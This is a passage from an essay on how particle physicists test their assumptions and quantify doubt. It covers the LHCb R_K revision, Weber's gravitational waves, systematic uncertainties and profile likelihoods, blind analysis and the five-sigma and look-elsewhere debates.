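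The LHCb collaboration (2021), in *Test of lepton universality in beauty-quark decays*, reported R_K = 0.846, with a total uncertainty of +0.044 and −0.041. This was 3.1 sigma below the prediction and, if it had held up, would have required physics beyond the Standard Model. Two checks were consistent with the expected value of 1. The ratio of J/ψ decays into muons and electrons was 0.981 ± 0.020, and a similar test with a heavier relative of the J/ψ gave 0.997 ± 0.011. Pions and kaons, which are particles made of quarks, sometimes look like electrons in the detector. LHCb judged that its electron requirements had made the background from decays with two such misidentifications negligible.

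In December 2022, the LHCb collaboration published a new analysis of the same collisions, *Test of lepton universality in b→sℓ+ℓ− decays*. The table compares the two analyses. The misidentification rates are for the most recent data, under the earlier and the new electron requirements.

| | 2021 analysis | 2022 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| R_K | 0.846 | 0.949 |
| Statistical uncertainty | +0.042, −0.039 | +0.042, −0.041 |
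| Systematic uncertainty | ±0.012 | ±0.022 |
| Pions misidentified as electrons | 1.50% | 0.80% |
| Kaons misidentified as electrons | 1.23% | 0.16% |

The new value is about one sigma from 1. The stricter requirements for electrons account for 0.064 of the change, and an estimate of the remaining misidentified particles accounts for another 0.038. Chance cannot easily explain the change, since *b→sℓℓ and Lepton Universality at LHCb* (2023) puts the expected scatter from differences in the selected events at only 0.033.

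Simulation had not revealed the problem because the background comes from very many different B decays, many of them poorly known. LHCb simulated a representative selection and found that each decay contributed a negligible amount, but their combined contribution was not negligible. Eliminating alternatives one at a time can miss this kind of combined effect.

For the 2022 analysis, LHCb physicists used a control sample of candidates that failed the strict electron requirements but met looser ones. Most of these were pions and kaons. To estimate how many pions and kaons had entered the signal region, the physicists needed to know how many pass the strict requirements for every one that fails. They measured these ratios in each range of momentum and angle, using decays of another particle, the D*, in which the momenta alone show which track is a pion and which is a kaon. The method assumes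 that pions and kaons from D* decays behave in the detector like those in the control sample. As a check, LHCb left out the background estimate and made the electron requirements stricter in stages. R_K drifted at first and then levelled off at a value compatible with the published one. With the estimate included, it did not drift.

The 2021 checks could not have exposed the error. A misidentified pion adds to n_e and so lowers R_K. With the 2022 numbers, about 145 false electron decays on top of the 1,190 real ones would be enough to lower R_K from 0.949 to 0.846. The same 145 in the sample of 718,900 J/ψ decays would have changed the J/ψ ratio by 0.02 per cent, far less than its uncertainty of 2 per cent. The J/ψ check tested the assumption that LHCb knew its efficiencies, which was sound, but it hardly tested the assumption about background.

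Later measurements agree with the Standard Model. For high-mass pairs of electrons or muons, the LHCb collaboration (2025) found a ratio of 1.08 (+0.11, −0.09) in *Measurement of the branching fraction ratio R_K at large dilepton invariant mass*. *Flavour Changing Neutral Current decays at LHCb* (Langenbruch, 2026) gives LHCb's result for decays to an excited kaon, also with high-mass pairs, as 1.08 (+0.14, −0.12). *Test of lepton flavor universality in B±→K±μ+μ− and B±→K±e+e− decays* (CMS Collaboration, 2024) reports 0.78 (+0.47, −0.23) from a different detector, which is too imprecise to favour either of LHCb's values.

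The muon decays on their own still disagree with the Standard Model by about four sigma in a combined fit. Langenbruch does not claim new physics, because the predictions for these decays depend on strong-force effects that cancel in R_K. LHCb has started to estimate some of those effects from its own data. Juan Castella's *Recent results in b → sℓℓ transitions at LHCb* (2026) reports that in one such analysis the main parameter is only 2.1 sigma from its predicted value, although the analysis itself needs a model of the effects.

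### Weber's gravitational waves and the experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins argued, against Franklin, that calibration cannot independently show that an apparatus works properly. Physicists call a result correct if a properly working apparatus produced it, but they judge whether an apparatus works properly by whether it gives correct results. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress. It causes little trouble when the right answer is already known, as with the Balmer series, but someone looking for an undetected phenomenon has no known answer to check against.

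Collins's main example was the search for gravitational waves, the ripples in space and time that general relativity implies. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them with large metal bars that should vibrate when a wave passes. Six other experiments found nothing. Collins argued that they differed too much from Weber's to count as repetitions, and that no formal criterion could show whose detector was working. He concluded that physicists settled the matter by negotiation, in which careers and social interests played a part.

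*Experiment in Physics* gives Franklin's reply. Weber's critics fed acoustic pulses of known energy into their detectors and found them in the output. Weber could not detect such pulses, and neither could the critics when they used his method of analysis. The critics exchanged data and programs and confirmed one another's results. They preferred a linear method of analysis to Weber's nonlinear one, but they also applied his method to their own data and still found no waves. They also searched for longer pulses, in case the waves did not have the expected pulse length.

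Weber's own analysis had serious faults. A programming error produced false coincidences between his two detectors, and he also reported coincidences between data sets recorded four hours apart. A passing wave could not have caused the second group, since it would reach both detectors at almost the same moment.

Most of these checks avoid the regress. Physicists don't need to know whether gravitational waves exist to find out whether a detector registers a pulse of known energy, whether a program contains an error, or whether a method finds coincidences in data that cannot contain any. The regress would be a serious obstacle if the only way to test an apparatus were to see whether it detected the disputed phenomenon, but Weber's apparatus could be tested in other ways.

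Collins is right that calibration has limits. An acoustic pulse is not a gravitational wave, so Weber's critics had to assume that a detector responds to both in the same way. The R_K measurement shows that such an assumption can fail. LHCb used J/ψ decays as a stand-in for the rare decays, and they passed every check, but their share of background was different. Someone determined to defend Weber could always suggest another difference between pulses and waves. But LHCb's physicists found the relevant difference by measuring how often pions and kaons are mistaken for electrons in D* decays, which do not involve R_K, so they did not first have to decide what R_K should be.

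Franklin therefore shows that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's claim, though no rule obliged them to. He does not show that these reasons persuaded them, which is a historical question that cannot be settled by judging the quality of the arguments.

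## Expressing the remaining doubt as an uncertainty

Separate tests seldom settle an assumption completely. LHCb's J/ψ ratio in the 2021 analysis agreed with the expected value, but only to within two per cent, so the efficiencies could still have been wrong by about that much. To carry this doubt through to the result, physicists work out which other values of the assumption are still plausible and repeat the analysis with them. The resulting change in the answer is the systematic uncertainty from that assumption.

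In the earlier example of W production, a correction factor of 0.6 gave a cross section of 20,000 picobarns. Suppose tests of the detector show only that the correction factor lies between 0.59 and 0.61. The cross section is then between 19,670 and 20,340 picobarns, and physicists would report a systematic uncertainty of about 330 picobarns from this source.

They do the same for every assumption on the list and usually add the results in quadrature, taking the square root of the sum of the squares. Uncertainties of 3 and 4 per cent then combine to 5 per cent, because two unrelated errors are unlikely to both be large and in the same direction. If the errors are always in the same direction, the correct total is 7 per cent.

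ATLAS estimated such uncertainties for the correction factor in its 2016 measurement of W and Z production. Ritson and Staley reproduce the figures. The table gives the main ones, in per cent, for decays that produce electrons.

| Assumption | W⁺ | W⁻ | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet energies | 1.7 | 1.7 | none |
| Finding and identifying electrons | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Electron energies | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
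| Other collisions in the same crossing | 0.4 | 0.3 | below 0.1 |
| Trigger | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Parton distributions | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total, with smaller sources | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Jet energies matter for the W because they affect the estimate of the neutrino's momentum, whereas a Z that decays into two electrons produces no neutrino. For the W, perfect knowledge of everything except the jet energies would lower the total uncertainty only from 1.9 to 1.7 per cent. Physicists can therefore see from a list of uncertainties by source which assumption to work on next.

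### Nuisance parameters and the profile likelihood

Varying assumptions one at a time ignores the information the data contain about them. In most large analyses, physicists therefore represent each uncertain assumption by a nuisance parameter, a quantity not of interest in itself, and fit it along with the quantity they want to measure. The fit uses the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data for given values of all the parameters.

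In the simplest case, an experiment counts n events. The theory predicts S signal events, and the background B(α) depends on one nuisance parameter α. A separate measurement, perhaps from a control sample, has given the value a for this parameter, with uncertainty δ. The likelihood is

L(μ, α) = Pois(n | μS + B(α)) × Gaus(a | α, δ)

The signal strength μ is 1 if the theory is right and 0 if there is no signal. The first factor is the probability of counting n events when the average is μS + B(α). The second is the probability, on a bell curve of width δ, that the separate measurement would give a if the true value were α. The second factor shrinks quickly as α moves away from a, so the best fit moves α away from a only if that raises the first factor enough to compensate.

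To test a particular μ, physicists find the value α_μ that makes L largest while μ stays fixed. They also find the pair μ̂, α̂ that makes L largest overall. The profile likelihood ratio compares the two:

t(μ) = −2 ln [ L(μ, α_μ) / L(μ̂, α̂) ]

A large t means that the tested value of μ fits the data poorly even when the assumption takes its most favourable value. With enough events, the square root of t is roughly the distance in sigma between the data and the tested value of μ. If an analysis has many assumptions, L has one Gaussian factor for each.

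Suppose that an experiment counts 150 events where physicists expect 100 from background alone. A quick estimate of the significance is

sigma ≈ (n − B) / √(B + σ_B²)

where σ_B is the uncertainty in the expected background. If physicists know the background exactly, only chance blurs the count, by about √100 = 10 events, and the excess of 50 is five sigma. If they know it to within 10 events, the combined spread is √(100 + 100), or about 14, and the same excess is 3.5 sigma. If they know it to within 20, the spread is about 22 and the excess is 2.2 sigma. Background alone would produce such an excess about once in 5,000 tries in the second case and once in 80 in the third.

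The profile likelihood gives slightly lower values.

| Uncertainty in the background | Quick formula | Profile likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0 events | 5.0 sigma | 4.7 sigma |
| 10 events | 3.5 sigma | 3.3 sigma |
| 20 events | 2.2 sigma | 2.1 sigma |

With an uncertainty of 10 events, the best explanation without any signal is that the true background is about 122 events and the other 28 are due to chance. The background would then be about 22 events above the estimate, or 2.2 times the uncertainty. Anyone who attributes the excess to the background can therefore see how far off the estimate would have to be, and how improbable that is.

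The quick formula overstates the significance because it assumes that event counts follow a bell curve, when large upward fluctuations are more common than a bell curve predicts. The error is small for 100 events but serious for a few. If physicists expect one event and see five, the formula gives four sigma, but the exact probability is about 0.4 per cent, or 2.7 sigma. In *Measurements of the Higgs boson production, fiducial and differential cross-sections* (2026), ATLAS used a profile likelihood fit and checked it with pseudo-experiments, which are simulated repetitions of the measurement. For bins with fewer than three events, ATLAS used the uncertainty from the pseudo-experiments instead of the one from the fit.

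More data do not always help. In the third case, the background uncertainty is 20 per cent. With a hundred times as many collisions, the excess would be 5,000 events on an expected background of 10,000, known to within 2,000, and the significance would still be only 2.5 sigma. To do better, physicists would have to learn more about the background.

A fit can also understate the uncertainty in an assumption. Physicists check how far each nuisance parameter has moved from its separately measured value and whether the data have narrowed its range. If the range has become much narrower than the separate measurement allowed, they may have modelled the assumption too simply. For instance, one nuisance parameter might stand for several unrelated errors, so that data about one of them wrongly reduce the uncertainty on the others. Splitting the parameter into independent parts can reveal the mistake.

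In some recent analyses, ATLAS uses neural networks to estimate likelihoods event by event instead of counting events in the bins of a histogram. *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* (2024) describes the method. A network is trained to distinguish events simulated under two hypotheses. If it gives an event the score s, then s/(1 − s) estimates how much more probable the event is under one hypothesis than under the other. To vary an assumption, ATLAS simulates events with the assumption at its best value and shifted up and down by its uncertainty. Further networks estimate how much each shift changes the probability of each event, and ATLAS interpolates between the three settings. The paper demonstrates this with two uncertain assumptions, whereas a full analysis usually has 100 to 200. In *Measurement of off-shell Higgs boson production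 in the H*→ZZ→4ℓ decay channel* (2024), which concerns Higgs bosons with far more than their usual mass, the method raised the expected significance from 0.5 to 1.3 sigma on the same collisions. A badly trained network only makes a histogram analysis less sensitive, but it can bias the result of an event-by-event analysis. In *Defining a Minimum Resolution for Unbinned Analyses*, Szewc (2026) warns that errors in a learned background model are hard to express as an uncertainty. He proposes comparing the model with background-only data and discarding events in the region where the model is unreliable. In *Proton Structure from Neural Simulation-Based Inference at the LHC*, Barrué, Benato and colleagues (2026) found that neural likelihoods could also determine parton distributions more precisely than histograms, with systematic uncertainties included.

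### Testing a hypothesis that the analysis assumed

Ritson and Staley call it evidential circularity when physicists use a result to support a hypothesis that they assumed in producing it, as ATLAS can do with parton distributions. The search for the Higgs boson was not circular in this way, because physicists assumed many parts of the Standard Model but not the existence of the Higgs boson. Ritson and Staley argue that such circularity can be harmless, although a common view is that an experiment may rely on theory only if that theory is independent of the one under test. They set out the reasoning in three stages.

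1. Analysts choose one value for each assumption and calculate a single number. For the ratio of W⁺ to W⁻ production at ATLAS, the number is 1.295. It is useless for testing theories, because nobody can tell how much a repetition would differ.
2. They add the statistical uncertainty, which gives 1.295 ± 0.003. Physicists can now compare the result with predictions. But if the analysis assumed hypothesis H and the result agrees with H, the argument for H is circular, and if any other assumption is false, the argument is unsound.
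3. They repeat the analysis with plausible alternatives to the assumptions and report a range that covers the answers, 1.295 ± 0.003 ± 0.010. To a critic who points out that they assumed H, they can reply that an analysis based on an alternative to H gives an answer in the same range.

Theorists' predictions for this ratio depend on which set of parton distributions they use, and these predictions differ enough for the measurement to distinguish between some of them. The measured ratio agrees with the prediction from CT14nnlo and disagrees with the one from ABM12. The choice of parton distributions in the ATLAS simulations barely affects the measured ratio and contributes only 0.1 per cent to the uncertainty in the correction factor. The argument for CT14nnlo is therefore hardly circular, even though the simulations used an older set from the same group.

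The measured ratio of W to Z production, 10.31 ± 0.04 ± 0.20, does not separate the rival sets. Its total uncertainty is 2 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for the ratio of W⁺ to W⁻. The table of uncertainties suggests that the difference comes from errors in the jet energies, which change the W⁺ and W⁻ rates by nearly the same amount and largely cancel in their ratio. These errors do not affect the Z, so they remain in the ratio of W to Z. Ritson and Staley call a result sensitive when the gap between rival predictions is large compared with the uncertainty. If a result depended heavily on the hypothesis under test, its uncertainty would be large and its sensitivity low, so nobody could use it to support that hypothesis.

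The systematic uncertainty also weakens results. The measured ratio of W⁺ to W⁻ would have excluded one more set of parton distributions if its only uncertainty were statistical, but the systematic uncertainty makes that set compatible with the data.

Ritson and Staley use the same reasoning against holism. They accept Duhem's non-separability, since nobody can measure the ratio without assumptions. But physicists can list the assumptions that matter, which limits the problem to those, and measure how strongly the result depends on each one. Someone who wants to save ABM12 by blaming the electron energies, for example, has to explain how a plausible error in them could move the ratio by more than ATLAS calculated. Beauchemin, whose account of the W measurement they build on, concluded that it favoured a more holistic view of science. Ritson and Staley conclude the opposite. They think the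 method supplies the detail that Duhem's good sense lacked, with good sense becoming the judgement of how much risk of error to accept.

Beauchemin and Staley (2025), in *How uncertainty and underdetermination allow measurement to produce useful results*, add an account of where the variations come from. The aim of a measurement and the equipment available do not dictate how to carry it out. A person measuring a diameter with a caliper can correct for the temperature of the object, the temperature of the scale, the roughness of the contact and the play between the legs, or can leave some of these out to save effort. The uncertainty records how much the answer would change under other reasonable choices, so physicists who would have chosen differently can still use the result.

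This benefit comes with a loss of sensitivity. If a result is x ± Δx and two theories predict values less than 2Δx apart, both may agree with it. Beauchemin and Staley do not think this justifies scepticism, because physicists can use the same calculation to work out how much improvement they need and where to look for it. In the ratio of W to Z, the systematic uncertainty is five times the statistical one, so more collisions alone would hardly help.

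### What the variations can miss

The strength of the reply to the charge of circularity depends on which alternatives the analysts tried. If they never tried the rival hypothesis, or one that differs from their own in the same way, they cannot say that it would have led to the same answer. They also cannot express an error as an uncertainty if nobody has thought of it.

An older measurement shows how this can happen to a careful experimenter. In 1876 the French physicist Alfred Cornu measured the speed of light by sending a beam through the gaps of a turning toothed wheel to a distant mirror and back. Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, describe how he spent some 75 pages on possible errors, from irregular teeth to the conditions in which he observed the light. He argued that each was small enough for his target precision of 0.1 per cent, and gave his result as 300,400 ± 300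 kilometres per second. Hippolyte Fizeau, who invented the method, had published his result in 1849 without an uncertainty, although he too varied the conditions and averaged 28 measurements. Beauchemin and Staley conclude that scientists can examine the uncertainty of a measurement seriously without putting a number on it. That seems right, but the number lets others check the examination. The speed of light is now fixed at 299,792 kilometres per second, which is about 600 below Cornu's value, or twice his stated uncertainty. One such miss can be bad luck, but it can also mean that an error was missing from his list or larger than he thought.

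LHCb's R_K measurement is a clearer case because physicists later found the cause. The 2021 analysis treated misidentified particles as negligible, but they shifted the result by more than eight times its systematic uncertainty. Varying the other assumptions would not have revealed this.

Ritson and Staley concede that no procedure can generate every relevant alternative, and say that their method reduces the risk without removing it. When the method is used, a critic can no longer object only that some assumption might be false, since the uncertainty already allows for many such errors. The critic has to name an error that the analysts left out or underestimated and show that it could change the result enough to matter. The R_K case shows that critics can sometimes do this, and that they may come from within the collaboration.

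The sizes of the variations are also partly a matter of judgement, although analysts now have to state that judgement as a number that others can dispute. The factor of two for the energy scales in QCD calculations, for example, is only a convention. In other cases, physicists have only two simulation programs and take the difference between their answers as the uncertainty, even though the programs might agree and both be wrong. Beauchemin and Staley, in *Making measurement useful*, note that even the international guide to expressing measurement uncertainty describes its rules as no substitute for critical thinking, honesty and professional skill.

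Ritson and Staley describe the method as a form of robustness analysis, the philosopher William Wimsatt's term for checking what stays the same when one reaches a conclusion in several independent ways. Another objection, from the philosopher Jacob Stegenga, is that scientists have to judge how independent the ways are, and they base that judgement on background assumptions that are themselves uncertain. Stegenga doubts that any general criterion can pick out the problematic assumptions.

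Ritson and Staley reply that physicists do this case by case and do not need a general criterion. Physicists also need only a weak kind of independence, in which the alternative assumption might be right if the original is wrong. This is a good answer for assumptions that analysts have varied, but it does not help with those that all the variants share, such as QCD itself when ATLAS compared Alpgen with Sherpa. Stegenga's objection also applies to the sum in quadrature, which gives too small a total if two errors that analysts treat as unrelated have a common cause.

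### When the uncertainty is itself uncertain

Statisticians have begun to include doubt about the size of a systematic uncertainty in their calculations. Cowan (2018), in *Statistical Models with Uncertain Error Parameters*, proposed treating the quoted size as an estimate of an unknown true size, with a relative uncertainty ε. If the quoted uncertainty is 10 events and ε is 0.3, the true size could easily be 7 or 13. Canonero and Cowan (2024), in *Correlated Systematic Uncertainties and Errors-on-Errors in Measurement Combinations*, name ambiguous definitions of one sigma and comparisons between two alternatives as common sources of this doubt. For a size estimated from the scatter of n independent values, ε is 1/√(2(n − 1)), which is about 0.7 for two values and 0.1 for 51.

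The change affects the price of moving an assumption. In an ordinary fit, shifting a nuisance parameter by b times its quoted uncertainty adds b² to the measure of disagreement. In Cowan's model it adds

(1 + 1/(2ε²)) × ln(1 + 2ε²b²)

which is close to b² when ε is small and grows more slowly when ε is large. A shift of three times the quoted uncertainty costs 9 in an ordinary fit, 6.3 if ε is 0.3 and 4.8 if ε is 0.6. In the example with 150 events and a background of 100 ± 10, the significance falls from 3.3 sigma to about 3.0 and 2.6. Even these values are slightly too high, because the usual conversion from t to sigma becomes less accurate in this model.

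Canonero, Cowan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of errors-on-errors on the PDF determination from combined HERA data*, applied the model to parton distributions. HERA, a collider at the DESY laboratory in Hamburg, fired electrons and positrons at protons, and its measurements underlie most modern sets of distributions. A standard fit to 1,145 of these measurements gives a total disagreement, χ², of 1,363. If the theory and all the uncertainties were right, χ² should be about 1,131, give or take 48.

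The HERA data come with 169 systematic uncertainties that each affect many measurements. Canonero and colleagues first asked how much of the disagreement could come from misjudging the sizes of these uncertainties. They set ε to 0.6 for one source at a time, kept the source that improved the fit most, and repeated this until further sources made little difference. Seven sources lowered χ² by 57 units to 1,306, and one of them accounted for 37 of those units. The predicted rates typically changed by only 0.2 per cent, but the uncertainties on some of the distributions grew by up to a quarter.

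Choosing sources because they improve the fit can identify those that may be at fault, but it is a poor way to decide whether they are, since it favours whichever assumptions can best hide a failure of the theory. Canonero and colleagues therefore also assigned the values of ε in advance, based on what earlier HERA studies had reported about each source. With ε set to 0.6 for seven sources, 0.3 for forty and zero for the rest, χ² fell only to 1,328. These values are more realistic than the usual practice, which amounts to setting ε to zero everywhere, but they are still rough judgements.

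The HERA fit is also an instance of Duhem's problem. Physicists can reduce the total disagreement to 1,306 by treating the sizes of seven uncertainties as uncertain, or to 1,301 by keeping all the uncertainties as stated and using a more flexible formula for the distributions. Doing both reduces it to 1,254, still well above the expected value. These totals don't determine which change is right, yet for gluons that carry a very small share of the proton's momentum, the standard and flexible formulas give distributions whose uncertainty ranges do not overlap, even after Canonero and colleagues allow for uncertainty in the sizes of the uncertainties. They suggest going back to the source of uncertainty that accounted for most of the improvement and checking how the experimenters estimated its size.

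## Fixing the rules of analysis before seeing the result

Canonero and colleagues found that they could improve the HERA fit by choosing which uncertainties to doubt after seeing which choice helped most. Analysts who can see the result while choosing cuts and corrections have a similar freedom. A failed prediction does not show which assumption is wrong, so someone who wants to keep the theory can keep looking for faulty assumptions until the disagreement disappears. Someone who hopes for a discovery can stop looking as soon as an excess appears. Neither has to be dishonest, because most large analyses contain real faults. Physicists therefore try to fix the rules of analysis before they see the result.

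### How a known answer can bias an analysis

Often, many values of a cut are equally good. If analysts raise the minimum momentum of an electron from 20 to 21 GeV, the sensitivity may hardly change, but the result moves a little as individual events drop out. Anyone who chooses the cut after seeing the result can pick a value that moves it in the desired direction.

In *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, Klein and Roodman calculate how quickly such choices add up. If a region contains 2,500 background events and analysts apply ten cuts, each of which should keep 90 per cent of the events that reach it, about 872 events should survive, give or take 30. If the analysts tune each cut to keep one per cent more events in that region than it should, about 963 survive. The surplus of 91 events is three sigma, although there is no signal. Klein and Roodman add that gaining one per cent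 on every cut takes hard work, unless chance has already produced a surplus or the analysis is unusually sensitive to the cuts.

Analysts can also stop looking for errors too early. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes a common routine in which experimenters compare their result with the accepted value, look for a bug if the two disagree, and keep fixing bugs until they agree. Suppose the true value is 103, the accepted value is 100, and the analysis contains one error that raises the result by 3 and another that lowers it by 3. The experimenters first get 103, look for a bug, correct the error that raises the result, and get 100. They then stop and publish a wrong value that seems to confirm the accepted one.

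### Measurements that drifted towards expected values

Something like this may have happened in 1915, when Einstein and de Haas measured the g-factor of the electron, a number that relates its magnetism to its rotation. They expected 1 and found 1.02 ± 0.10, but the correct value is about 2. Jeng recounts in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* that the physicist Barnett had independently found 2.0 and 2.3. After hearing of Einstein and de Haas's result, Barnett repeated his experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4. Galison suggests that Einstein and de Haas corrected the errors that made g too high and left alone those that made it too low.

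Measurements of the speed of light show a similar pattern over a longer period. Four results from the 1930s cluster about 17 kilometres per second below the modern value. Klein and Roodman also compared measurements of four quantities, including the neutron lifetime, with the average accepted at the time and with the modern one. For 83 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of measurements, χ² was 131 relative to the earlier averages and 250 relative to the modern ones, so the results were closer to what the experimenters already believed.

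Klein and Roodman acknowledge that these patterns do not prove that expectations caused the drift. Experimenters who use the same technique can share an unnoticed error. *Not Normal* (2016) reports that physics measurements agree better when they are published close together in time, while medical measurements do not, and attributes the pattern in physics to either expectations or common methods.

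Shared technique is a weaker explanation in a case where experimenters knew the ratio they should find, which was 1. They were comparing the absolute ohm with the ohm kept by the US National Bureau of Standards. According to Jeng, their results lay so close to 1 that, given the stated uncertainties, chance would produce such a cluster only once in 200 tries. Overstated uncertainties would also make the results look too close, but experimenters had understated their uncertainties for the other constants in the same survey.

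### How physicists hide the answer

In a blind analysis, physicists hide the result from themselves until they have fixed the method. Frank Dunnington did this in the early 1930s when measuring the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The result depended on an angle in the apparatus, so Dunnington asked the machinist to make it close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees, and measured the angle only at the end.

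The modern practice began around 1990 with E791, an experiment at the Brookhaven laboratory that looked for a kaon decaying into a muon and an electron. The Standard Model gave no reason to expect this decay, so a few events could have decided whether there was a discovery. Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes the method, called a hidden signal box.

1. The analysts work out where signal events would appear and hide all events in a box around that region. They make the box somewhat larger than necessary, so that they can still adjust the edges of the signal region without bias.
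2. They choose the cuts and estimate the background from simulation, control samples and events outside the box.
3. They check that the method predicts the control samples correctly. They may also look at a small part of the hidden data, but they must then leave that part out of the final result if they want to call the analysis fully blind.
4. Colleagues review the analysis, and any changes happen at this stage. At BABAR, an experiment that studied B mesons in California, a wider group or a review committee had to be satisfied before anyone looked.
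5. The analysts open the box and publish what they find.

A hidden box does not suit the precise measurement of a quantity, because every event contributes to the answer. The KTeV experiment at Fermilab was measuring ε′/ε, a small number that describes a difference between matter and antimatter in kaon decays. Its fitting program displayed

hidden value = ±(ε′/ε) + C

where the program chose both the sign and the constant C at random and kept them secret. Suppose that the real answer is 0.002, the sign is minus and C is 0.010. The analysts see 0.008. If a better calibration raises the answer to 0.0025, they see 0.0075, so they know how much the correction matters but not whether it moved the result towards the prediction. KTeV removed the disguise one week before announcing its result.

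Searches for a new particle of unknown mass are harder to blind, since there is no single region of the data to hide. Roodman suggests that analysts can still choose the cuts without looking for bumps if they can estimate the background independently of the region they will search. Measuring how often a particle decays in a particular way is also hard to blind, because analysts have to study the signal itself. Here Roodman suggests fixing the method on part of the data or mixing in an unknown amount of simulated data.

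Blinding can also make physicists miss an unexpected result. Klein and Roodman quote a physicist who searched for a rare pion decay and focused on removing background, because an earlier experiment had put the rate below one in a million. The true rate was about a hundred times higher, and the signal would have been visible on the first day. Looking at a small sample of the data would have avoided this.

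If a collaboration finds a fault after unblinding and corrects it, the analysis is no longer fully blind by the strict standard in *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results*, which requires accepting the result without changing any step. The sensible course is still to correct the fault, publish the values before and after, and give up the claim to full blindness, since nobody gains from a number known to be wrong. Readers can then ask whether the analysts would have found the fault if they had liked the first answer. Chekanov (2021) complains in *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics* that physicists blind their searches inconsistently and that papers often fail to describe how strictly they did it, which makes that question difficult to answer.

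William Fairbank's search for free quarks, the same problem Morpurgo worked on, gives direct evidence that blinding can change a result. Fairbank's group reported charges of −0.343 ± 0.011, 0.001 ± 0.033 and +0.328 ± 0.007 on small niobium spheres, in units of the electron's charge. The outer two are close to the one third that quarks should carry. Other groups found no free quarks, so Fairbank's group added a secret random offset to the raw data and repeated the calculations. This time the charges were +0.189 ± 0.02 and +0.253 ± 0.02, which fit no major theory. The group and the data were the same, but the analysts could no longer see where the result was heading. This one case cannot show how often blinding changes a result.

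### From three sigma to five

Physicists also have to decide in advance how large a surplus must be before they call it a discovery. They start from the p-value, the probability that background alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For a surplus, three sigma corresponds to a p-value of about 1 in 740, four sigma to about 1 in 32,000 and five sigma to about 1 in 3.5 million.

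The p-value is not the probability that a given surplus is due to background. In 1968 the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld estimated that the field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. Chance alone would then yield about 135 bumps of three sigma and three of four sigma every year. If ten real new particles had also appeared as three-sigma bumps, 135 of the 145 bumps would have been false. At five sigma, chance would produce a bump only once in 35 years, and Rosenfeld advised theorists to wait for nearly five sigma. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) recounts this history and describes a test from the same period. A program called GAME hid an experimenter's real histogram among a hundred simulated ones that contained no signal. The first experimenter to try it judged two of the simulated histograms significant and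 saw nothing of interest in the others, including the real one.

Staley (2016), in *Pragmatic warrant for frequentist statistical practice*, cites Franklin's finding that the five-sigma standard gained its present importance only around the discovery of the top quark. In 1994 the CDF experiment at Fermilab claimed only "evidence" for that particle, at 2.8 sigma. In 1995 CDF claimed "observation" at 5.0 sigma, and its rival D0 did so at 4.6 sigma.

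### The look-elsewhere effect

Rosenfeld's argument applies to a single search as well. Suppose that analysts look for a bump in 50 independent places and find one of three sigma. The chance that background alone produces such a bump in at least one of the places is

1 − (1 − 0.00135)⁵⁰ = 0.065

or 6.5 per cent, which corresponds to 1.5 sigma. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. They call 0.00135 the local p-value and 0.065 the global one, and the ratio between them, here about 48, the trial factor. A local significance of five sigma in the same search becomes 4.2 sigma.

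In practice the places are not separate, because analysts slide the position of a possible bump continuously along the mass scale. Grosso and colleagues give an approximation for bumps much narrower than the range:

trial factor ≈ 1 + κ × (range / width of the bump)

Here κ is about 0.93 at three sigma and 1.5 at five. If the range is 50 times the width, the trial factor is about 47 at three sigma and 74 at five. For the Higgs boson, ATLAS reported a local significance of 5.9 sigma and a global significance of 5.1 sigma over masses from 110 to 600 GeV.

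The correction for the look-elsewhere effect depends on what counts as elsewhere. A student might count only the places in one histogram, while the head of the collaboration might count every analysis its members have done. CDF once searched 5,036 mass distributions together and estimated the global p-value by repeating the whole search on simulated background. Nobody formally corrects for everything a laboratory does. Grosso and colleagues recommend that analysts state which definition they used and apply the five-sigma threshold to the global value instead of the local one.

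Machine learning makes the count harder. A neural network trained on the data to find any kind of anomaly can adapt to chance fluctuations anywhere, so there is no list of places to count. Grosso and colleagues recommend repeating the entire procedure, including the training, on simulated data without a signal. Where that takes too much computing, analysts can train the network on one part of the data and test it on another.

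Even agreement between two experiments can be misleading. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) reports that ATLAS and CMS both saw an excess of photon pairs with a mass near 750 GeV, at 3.9 and 3.4 sigma, which disappeared when they collected more data.

### The dispute over five sigma

A few days after physicists announced the Higgs boson in July 2012, the statistician Tony O'Hagan, prompted by Dennis Lindley, wrote to fellow Bayesians to ask why physicists required evidence as extreme as five sigma. Bayesians assign probabilities to hypotheses and revise them as data arrive. O'Hagan argued that the threshold makes sense only if the Higgs boson was very improbable beforehand or a false announcement would have dire consequences, and asked whether anyone had told physicists "what bad science that is". Mayo quotes the letter in *Experimental Flukes and Statistical Modeling in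 the Higgs Discovery* and replies that physicists had seen too many bumps in their data disappear and wanted to test the claim severely before making it.

Staley's defence is pragmatic. To claim a discovery, physicists have to show others that the data differ from what would be expected without the new particle. A p-value measures that difference without requiring agreement on how probable the particle was beforehand, whereas the result of a Bayesian calculation depends on that probability. The threshold is high because other physicists will build on a discovery claim and a false one would damage public trust. Staley grants that these reasons do not determine an exact threshold, but in effect accepts O'Hagan's second condition and holds that the Higgs search met it.

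Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, raises a deeper difficulty, which is that a p-value and a Bayesian calculation can favour opposite hypotheses. Suppose that a measurement with uncertainty σ lies z sigma from the value that the accepted theory predicts, and that under the rival theory the deviation could have had any size over a much wider range τ. The Bayes factor, which is the factor by which the data change the odds in favour of the accepted theory, is then roughly

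(τ / σ) × exp(−z²/2)

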